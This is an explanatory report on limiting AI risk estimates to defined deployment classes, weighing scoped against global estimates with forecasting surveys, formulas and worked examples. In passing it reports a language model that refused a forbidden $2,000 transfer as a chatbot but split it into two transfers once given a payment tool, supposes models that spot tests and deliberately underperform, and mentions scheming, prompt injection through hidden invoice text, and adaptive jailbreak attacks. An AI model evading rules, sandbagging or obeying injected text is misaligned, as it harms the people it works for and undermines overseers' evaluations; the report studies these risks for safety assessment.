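# Limiting AI risk estimates to a defined class of deployments: what it makes measurable and what it leaves out

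## What it means to limit a risk estimate to a class of deployments

A risk estimate for an AI system is a judgement of how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Developers, regulators and customers want such estimates before they release a model, buy it or connect it to something important. But a general-purpose model has many uses. The same weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds) can be used in a homework helper or a hospital's record system, and there is no agreed method for estimating the risk of every use together. One common response is to estimate only the risk of one model in one defined setting, which is called a scoped estimate. A global estimate covers all uses of AI, or all uses of one model, whatever the cause of the harm.

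### One model in two settings

The same model can pose different risks in different deployments. Suppose a firm gives its staff a text-only assistant, and a person decides what to do with each answer. Later the firm uses the same model as an agent, a system that can also act through software. The agent writes and runs code, and it can pay suppliers from the company's bank account. If the assistant misreads an invoice, a person has to act on the mistake before any money moves. If the agent misreads it, the agent can make the wrong payment itself.

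Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran an experiment close to this pair in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They built a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get around the limit. They gave two language models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same requests and rules with and without a working transfer tool. Llama never advised breaking the rules when it lacked the tool, but when it had the tool it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed, and in 63% of cases where the request was worded most plainly. In one example, a model that had declined to move $2,000 as a chatbot made two transfers of $1,000 once it had the tool.

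Part of that jump comes from the test's design, since a chatbot can't make a forbidden transfer at all. The models are also old, and the money was imaginary. The result still supports the narrower claim that Llama's clean record in text did not predict what it did with a payment tool.

Newer models show the same dependence on setting, though much less uniformly. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first bare and then inside five "harnesses", the prompts and software that turn a model into a scientific agent. Bare GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer in three tries to 2% of the requests. That rose to 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent but stayed at 2% inside another, STELLA. For GPT-6-Luna, the latest model tested, harnesses barely changed the results on plain requests. But an adaptive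 attack, which rewrites each request in light of the model's replies, succeeded against it 2% of the time bare and 8–30% of the time in a harness. The absolute numbers deserve some caution because GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, graded all the answers. The comparison between bare models and harnesses is more reliable because both used the same requests and grader.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that one has to specify a context before one can "meaningfully ask an AI safety question". Their best example is phishing. An email that urges the recipient to open an attachment is ordinary in itself. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

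*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and several other failures, and they allow exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model. That seems right, but it concerns where to apply them. A model that refuses more requests may well carry less risk in most settings, while the amount of risk still differs from one setting to another.

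A formal definition makes the same point. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated time:

$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

Here ω is a possible outcome of the system's interaction with its surroundings, L(ω) is the amount of harm in that outcome, and p(ω) is its probability. For catastrophic risk (the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society), one can set L to 1 for outcomes that bad and 0 for the rest, so that R is the probability of a catastrophe. The probabilities depend on who uses the system and what it can access. Risk is therefore, in Banerjee and Raju's words, "not an intrinsic scalar property of an AI model considered in isolation", and R can be estimated only for a specified setting.

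### The six parts of a deployment class

A scoped estimate needs a description of its setting that is exact enough for someone else to tell whether a given use falls inside it. A deployment class is a set of uses of an AI system, fixed by the model, users, tools, safeguards, setting and period it covers. For the firm's two systems, the descriptions might look like this:

| Part | Staff assistant | Payment agent |
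|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version | The same version |
| Users | Employees with a login | Finance staff, plus suppliers whose invoices the agent reads |
| Tools | None | Code execution, bank account |
| Safeguards | Filter on harmful requests | The same filter, a payment cap, human approval above a set sum |
| Setting | Internal advice that a person acts on | Live payments to outside companies |
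| Period | One year | A three-month trial |

The suppliers are easy to miss because they have no login, but they can affect what the agent does through an invoice containing hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction.

Two products can share a model and still belong to different deployment classes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. Each section of the card identifies the configuration that Anthropic evaluated, which matters because testing one product would not establish the risk of the other.

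The "tools" part needs more detail than a list of software. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances, the resources through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, the authorisations to use them. The bank account is an affordance, and the right to pay up to a certain sum without asking is a permission. The paper concentrates on these outside factors because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of human control. This is also much of the appeal of defining a class, since a firm can look up which accounts its agent holds but not what the agent would do in every situation where it could misuse them.

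The setting affects both which harms matter and how much harm there is. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives the example of a clinic that runs a model on its own machines. This improves privacy, but the main danger may then be that the model relies on outdated medical evidence. Google's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones.

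In practice, it is often unclear which deployments belong to a class. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no standard way to list what a system depends on when several vendors supply its parts. They also warn that companies may game categories to escape regulation, and that a badly specified category can lead people to treat a risky system as low-risk.

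### Narrowing by harm, cause and time

The scope of an estimate consists of the deployment class and the kinds and causes of harm it includes. An estimate can therefore be narrow in ways that a description of the deployment doesn't reveal.

Some estimates count only certain harms. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act direct companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks that materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The payment agent could empty the firm's account every month without coming close to either threshold, so an estimate limited to catastrophic risks would leave those losses out. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, warns that a deployer could pick a definition of loss that favours approval, and recommends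 declaring the definition before anyone reads the results.

An estimate can also leave out some causes of harm. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the top-level claim was very broad, but the case itself appeared to cover only severe harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A reader who took the claim literally might think it also covered criminals misusing the model, or honest mistakes by the model.

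Time is one of the six parts of a class, but it is ambiguous. An estimate "for one year" might count the harms that happen during the year, or the harms that result from what the system does during the year. If thieves copy a model's weights in December and use them two years later, the two readings give different answers. This is one reason Banerjee and Raju's definition needs a time horizon, and a careful estimate would give dates for both the system's actions and the harms.

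### Scoped claims and conditional claims

A scoped claim is that the risk in a class of deployments is below x, while a conditional claim is that the risk is below x if certain assumptions hold. The two can look identical on the page, but they differ in whether anyone enforces the boundary of the class.

If the staff assistant has no bank credentials and the firm's network blocks connections to the payment system, then "text-only" is a fact about the deployment, and an estimate for the text-only class describes what the firm is running. But if "text-only" is only a line in a policy document and any team can plug in a tool, it is an assumption, and the estimate applies only while no team does so, even if nobody wrote that condition down.

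Some invented numbers show how much the "if" can cost. Say the text-only assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious loss in a year. Say there is a 5% chance that some team will connect it to the payment system, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious loss if that happens. The risk to the firm is then

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{51}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

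The original figure is still correct for the class, but it is about fifty times too low for the firm. More testing of the text-only assistant would not correct the underestimate, because nearly all the risk comes from the case where the assistant stops being text-only.

Enforcing the scope removes the need to assume that the estimate is about the right system. The estimate is still uncertain because, like every estimate, it rests on other assumptions, for example that a filter works as well in use as it did in tests.

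### Risk inside the class and everywhere else

A scoped estimate fits into a larger sum. For the chance of a catastrophe over some period:

$$P(\text{any}) \leq P(\text{inside the scope}) + P(\text{everything else})$$

"Everything else" is the residual, which covers whatever is outside the scope of the estimate: other deployments, causes the estimate leaves out, and harms that need several systems at once. For example, if the firm's payment agent and a supplier's invoicing agent could together cause a loss that neither would cause alone, that loss belongs in the residual. Because the residual includes these interactions, the inequality holds without assuming that the two sides are independent.

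Failures inside and outside the class are often not independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that deployments which share a model can go wrong in correlated ways. If the same flaw causes failures inside and outside the class in the same week, adding the two risks counts that week twice. The sum is then too high, which is safe for an upper limit. Banerjee and Raju instead divide risk by its sources in data, hardware and models, and they write their sum with an "approximately equal" sign because the sources interact.

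The total is also at least as large as the larger term. Suppose a developer shows that the risk inside a class is one in a million. If the risk from everything else is one in ten million, the total is at most 1.1 in a million, and the developer has accounted for most of it. If the risk from everything else is one in a hundred, the total is at least one in a hundred, and making the class ten times safer would barely reduce it.

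No one can tell from the figure for the class which of these situations they are in. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, someone who tested only the STELLA version of GPT-5.2 on plain requests would have correctly measured 2% harmful compliance and had no warning of the 72% in DrugAgent.

### The argument for scoped estimates

Supporters of scoped estimates can grant all of this. Their case is that a limited claim which people can check is a better guide to action than a comprehensive one which they can't. Set out in full, it has four premises:

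1. Nobody can check a global estimate well enough to base a decision on it.
2. For some defined deployment classes, people can check an estimate that well.
3. The system stays in its class.
4. What lies outside the scope is small, or someone assesses it separately, or it is not at issue in the decision.

The conclusion is that decisions should rest on scoped estimates.

Other fields already limit their safety claims in a similar way. A maker of automated vehicles states the roads, weather and speeds it designed a car for (the operational design domain) and makes its safety claims about those conditions. A UK defence standard, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites for its definition of a safety case, requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

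The first two premises are about what people can know, and both could be true even if the residual risk were enormous. On their own, they show only that a scoped estimate is the better-supported number. To base a decision on that estimate, one also needs the system to stay within the defined class of deployments and some way to account for the residual risk.

Premises 1 and 4 are also in some tension. If nobody can check an estimate of the risk from all uses of AI, it is hard to see how anyone could check that the residual, the risk from all uses but one, is small. The residual covers nearly as many uses and includes the same unknowns. So a supporter who relies heavily on premise 1 can't easily claim that the residual is small, and needs one of the other two options in premise 4.

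Whether the residual is "at issue" depends on who is deciding what. A firm choosing whether to raise its agent's payment cap can reasonably leave out what strangers do with the same model, since its choice hardly affects them. But a developer choosing whether to publish the model's weights needs to include strangers' use, because the decision is mostly about that use.

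## Can the risk from AI as a whole be estimated?

The first premise in the case for scoped estimates is that nobody can check a global estimate well enough to base a decision on it. People often put this more loosely and say that an estimate of the total risk is "unavailable". That could mean any of these:

- Nobody can give a number.
- People can give numbers, but they don't agree on a method for producing them.
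- The numbers are too imprecise to compare with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a decision-maker will not proceed.

One of these claims can be true without the other. Forecasters may share a method and still get a range too wide to use, or they may disagree about everything except whether the risk is above or below a threshold.

### The numbers people have given

It is simply false that nobody can give a number. One of the most discussed comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against human wishes. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically and permanently worsens humanity's prospects. Carlsmith split the route to it into six steps and gave each a probability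 on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
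| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the published probabilities, so the higher figure is a judgement that doesn't come from the calculation. He also warned against relying on the number. When he used low and high guesses for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

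Carlsmith's estimate covers every deployment but only a narrow set of causes. It leaves out, for example, people using AI to seize power for themselves. It is therefore a scoped estimate by this report's definitions.

A later essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), included the other causes. It estimated about a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) arrives by 2070. About half of that came from losing control of an AI system, and the rest from dangers that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If that split is roughly right, an estimate limited to loss of control would miss about half the risk.

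The 12% has a weak basis, though. The essay's elaborate tree of scenarios only divides up a total derived from forecasts on the site Metaculus. Users there gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if it did. Multiplying these gives 17%. The essay then divides by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get 26% for AI catastrophes of all kinds, including recoverable ones. This division assumes that AI would cause such a catastrophe only if AGI arrives by 2070. The essay also acknowledges that it is unclear how the Metaculus users reached their numbers.

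*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) notes that AI researchers surveyed for a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a median probability of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. These totals cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, rather than AI alone, though the two groups disagreed most about AI.

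Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's AI agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters gave the higher estimate this time, but the question covered far smaller disasters than the 2022 questions did, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about extinction.

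### Why forecasters don't share a method

People often estimate the chance of something new from how often similar things have happened. But any event can be grouped with others in many ways. An insurer can group a new driver with people of her age, people in her town or people with her make of car, and each group has a different crash rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek has argued that it also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, since they too have to decide which facts a probability should depend on.

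An insurer can at least check its choice against millions of later claims. Nobody has such records for AGI, and Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows how much the choice then matters. Writing in 2023, he worked out what several reference classes would imply about the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Weighted average | Lowest and highest |
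|---|---|---|
| Species that met a far more intelligent one | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Damage from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

Freitas-Groff averaged the classes in different ways and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest.

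Choosing a class doesn't end the difficulty, because one still has to count its members. Take the inventions that looked threatening, none of which has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a standard starting assumption for such cases (a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5). After *n* inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next invention a probability of

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

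Sorting the inventions into seven broad categories gives an estimate of about 6%, while listing eighty separate inventions gives about 0.6%. Both estimates use the same history, which doesn't determine whether gunpowder and dynamite count as one invention or two.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with its own until both are arguing from intuition again. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what somebody has to believe to reach a high or low number. For instance, people who worry a lot about AI tend to rely on the comparison with what humans did to other animals. This is a fair defence of reference classes as an aid to thinking, but a developer and a regulator who disagree about that comparison would still have no procedure for settling on a number.

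Carlsmith's approach avoids reference classes by breaking the event into steps. One objection is that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that shared Carlsmith's draft, one reader objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too sure. Another replied that good forecasters break problems into steps because people overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Carlsmith pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a three-step version and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to his original numbers.

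Some critics reject a step outright. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for this kind of catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, and that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes a version that strong. A reader who accepts this would replace Carlsmith's 40% or 65% with a number close to zero. According to the 2023 essay on loss of control, estimates from reviewers who used Carlsmith's framework differed by up to a factor of about a million.

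### Unknown uses and human responses

A global estimate also has to cover uses of AI that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers who study reactor accidents use the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about what a risk model has left out. People can keep adding known dangers to a list without knowing how many of all the dangers it covers.

The amount of harm also depends on how people react. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, says that the social impact of AI depends on where people deploy it, how they use it and "how different actors respond", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Carlsmith gave the fourth step of his argument a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller disasters to come first and people to react to them. Forecasting AI risk therefore involves forecasting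 politics. The forecast can also affect the outcome, since an alarming estimate may lead governments to take precautions that reduce the risk below the estimate.

Narrower estimates face this difficulty too. The Safety Report also says that tests alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, and it describes such gaps as limits on "any current assessment", which includes an assessment of one product in one office. But fewer people can change what happens in that office, and the firm that runs it controls many of those people.

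### Long discussion has not closed the gap

The disagreement in the 2022 tournament matters more because it persisted after people shared their evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially moved the other. Karger and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with both sides weighing evidence impartially. They think it fits better with people looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where the result was unlikely to embarrass them.

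A smaller study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked at why people disagree about AI risk. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical worked on the question of how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, beginning by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

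The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. More importantly, the gap barely narrowed, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the movement was also unrelated to the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

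The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find dangerous abilities such as self-copying or avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap on average. Much of the disagreement was about later events. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

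The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so their track records don't yet favor either group. Both underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt estimates that assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe increases with faster progress.

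The two groups agreed more on other questions. When asked about the next thousand years, and including severe harms short of extinction, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Experts and superforecasters were also fairly close in the 2026 survey about events with at least 50 deaths. They disagree most about extreme harm within this century, which is also where developers and governments most want an estimate.

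### The chance that the argument is wrong

So far the trouble has been that different arguments give different numbers. But even a single argument that everyone accepts may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + \bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A)$$

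A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. The rest of the formula accounts for the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

Suppose a report argues that the risk from some AI system is one in a billion. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

$$P(X) \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

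The real risk is about ten thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If more work brought the reported figure down to one in a trillion, the real risk would still be about 1 in 100,000.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance that a failure leads to catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives an overall chance of about one in a million.

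The paper's main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, but it also discusses an earlier safety study for an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the Brookhaven machine might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. The study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. Two researchers found a flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years. The study had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.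 A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, but this one was a poor reason for confidence until someone repaired it.

The formula matters most for claims of very low risk. If an argument puts the risk at 10% and is almost certainly sound, allowing for a mistake hardly changes the total. Global estimates of AI risk are less reliable, and nobody could claim that Carlsmith's six steps are 99.9% likely to be a sound guide. If the steps have a 50% chance of being sound, and the true risk could otherwise be anything from 0.01% to 30%, then his estimate of 5% becomes a total between 2.5% and 17.5%. Unlike in the accelerator case, the correction can raise or lower the estimate.

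### Does a narrower scope make the argument safer?

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be wrong, the model of the particular situation may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculations. Their breakdown is

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

where T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct.

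Narrowing the scope should make errors in the model and the calculations less likely, since there are fewer things to represent and fewer steps to get wrong, but the gain may be modest. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, cutting an argument from thirty steps to ten lowers the chance of a mistake from 0.3% to 0.1%.

Dividing the risk into classes helps much less with the theory. Many safety arguments for AI assume that a model behaves in use roughly as it did in tests. If a model can tell when someone is testing it and deliberately underperforms, that assumption can fail for the staff assistant, the payment agent and every other product built on the model. Separate arguments for each class would then share the same weakness.

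A model of a narrow problem can also be badly incomplete. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers only had to predict the behavior of one device in one place, and they understood the relevant physics. But their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient of the bomb that turned out to supply most of the energy. The narrow scope didn't prevent this error, because the missing factor was part of the bomb they were modeling.

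Limiting scope may help more by lowering the other term in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose the system has no tools and a person checks everything it produces. If those limits cut the chance of catastrophe after a failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the total falls from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million, even though the argument is just as likely to be wrong. This only works if the limits hold when the argument fails. If the mistake was to think that the system couldn't get around them, they offer no protection.

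Ord and colleagues also recommend using several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. However, two AI safety arguments that rely on the same test results are not independent.

A narrow class of deployments usually has a smaller risk than a broad one, so a developer can honestly arrive at a much smaller estimate for it. But the smaller the estimate, the more the total risk depends on whether the argument behind it is sound. A claim of one in a billion for a single product may be harder to justify than a claim of "a few percent" for AI as a whole, even though the product is far easier to study.

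### The case for estimating the total anyway

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a developer should have to estimate the total risk to society from its approach, even if this is difficult, and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. The three researchers speak for themselves and not for the whole institute.

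Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that the frameworks listed and planned for specific dangers, but put no probability on what the lists might have missed. They compare this to walking through a minefield, where avoiding the mines one can detect is only part of the job. Anthropic's framework at the time, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues say that evidence that the risk was below some stated level would have been a reason to leave it out. Poor understanding of a danger is a reason to widen the risk estimate, and a company that leaves the danger out in effect treats it as small.

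There is a more general version of this argument, which is natural for Bayesians, people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that guide action. Carlsmith puts it briefly when he says that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if we make no forecast. Suppose a developer expects a release to bring a benefit B and thinks a catastrophe would do harm L. If it is weighing expected benefits against expected harms, it should go ahead only when

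$$p < \frac{B}{L}$$

where p is the chance that the release causes the catastrophe. If the harm would be a million times as large as the benefit, going ahead makes sense only if p is below one in a million. A developer that releases the model while saying that nobody can estimate p has still acted as if p were below that line.

This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who treats "unavailable" as a reason to leave the rest of the risk out. But it establishes less than Collman and colleagues want. Acting commits the developer to an upper limit on p but gives no one a way to check whether p is below it. Also, the p in the formula is the difference this release makes to the total risk. For a decision like the one about the payment agent's cap, that difference falls almost entirely within one deployment class. For a company training the most capable model in the world, it also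 depends on how competitors react, and is nearly as hard to estimate as the total.

Risk estimates may also depend mostly on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities. Readers can also misunderstand the results. The institute's *Introducing LEAP*, about its panel of AI experts, corrected a figure that it first reported as a plain probability. The question had asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid.

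Collman and colleagues expect people to criticize the numbers and think this would be useful. If a company published its estimate, outsiders could see which assumptions kept it low and dispute them. They note that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop. NASA, however, has far more experience of rockets failing than anyone has of AI catastrophes. Inviting outside criticism is a good reason to publish an estimate even if it is a guess, but a guess still couldn't settle a dispute.

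### When a rough number is enough

Whether a global estimate is too imprecise to guide policy depends on how much risk a government will accept. The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. A government that would accept a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would carry on under the first estimate and stop under the second. If it would accept only a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would stop under either. Some of the sceptics recognised this. One wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance.

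Rough estimates can therefore support some broad decisions, such as whether AI risk deserves public money and attention. They are much less useful for deciding on a particular release. The limit for one model would have to be a fraction of the limit for AI as a whole, and the effect of one release would be too small to detect in estimates that range from 0.1% to 20%.

The first premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters usually give it. Global estimates exist, and some decisions would be the same under any of them. But nobody has a method that both the worried and the sceptical accept, or a figure precise enough to use when the threshold for a decision lies between their estimates. Most decisions about a single model or product need at least one of these.

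## How a narrower scope makes risk easier to measure

The second premise in the case for scoped estimates is that, for some deployment classes, people can check an estimate well enough to base a decision on it. Narrowing the scope can help in four ways, though a class may have only some of these advantages.

### What narrowing changes

Most simply, a narrower scope leaves fewer hazards to list. The payment agent from the earlier example could pay the wrong supplier, pay the same invoice twice or pay a fake one, and an experienced accountant could name most of the other ways a payment can go wrong. Nobody could write a comparable list for everything people might do with the same model. A short list can still have gaps, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb discovered, and the agent's ability to run code adds hazards that an accountant wouldn't think of. Removing code execution would probably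 shorten the list more than restricting the agent to one department would.

A narrow class also lets people run tests that resemble real use. The firm can run several years of its own invoices through the agent before it handles real money, while a developer that releases a chatbot to the public has to guess what people will ask it. Even in a narrow class, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use.

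Limited affordances can cap harm. If the agent's account never holds more than $50,000 and the bank allows no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than $50,000 before someone refills the account. The firm can know this without knowing anything about how the model behaves, which is unusual for a safety claim about AI. But the cap applies only to harm that passes through the account. If the agent can also run code on a machine with an internet connection, it might damage another company's systems, which the account balance wouldn't limit. Even the text-only assistant could explain to a criminal how to do something terrible, and the harm would depend on what the criminal can do.

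Finally, some classes produce failures that people can observe and count. Suppliers complain when their money doesn't arrive, so the firm will hear about most wrong payments within a month or two. The staff assistant can do less direct financial damage than the payment agent, but its failure rate is harder to measure because an employee who acts on bad advice may never find out that it was wrong.

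### What a clean test result shows

When people can count failures, ordinary statistics gives a limit on how often they happen. Suppose the firm tests the agent on *n* calls (a call is one request to the model) and sees no forbidden payments. If every call has the same probability *p* of failing and the calls are independent, the chance of *n* clean calls in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

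$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 300,000 clean calls, the bound is 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the firm would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good result. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

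Whether a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on how much the firm uses the agent and how bad a failure is. At 10 million calls a year, the bound allows 100 failures. If each one sends $500 to the wrong supplier, the firm loses at most about $50,000 a year and will probably recover some of it. The firm can compare this loss with the cost of paying clerks to do the work, and after release it can check the estimate against its own accounts. For losses of this kind, the second premise seems right. If the same model were approving drug doses in a hospital, 100 failures a year could mean 100 deaths, and an equally clean test would be far from sufficient.

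A single failure in the test would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need roughly 475,000 calls to support the same claim.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Calls are not independent if the firm runs each of 3,000 invoices a hundred times. If the agent handles a given invoice in much the same way every time, the firm has effectively tested 3,000 cases rather than 300,000, and the bound is closer to 1 in 1,000.

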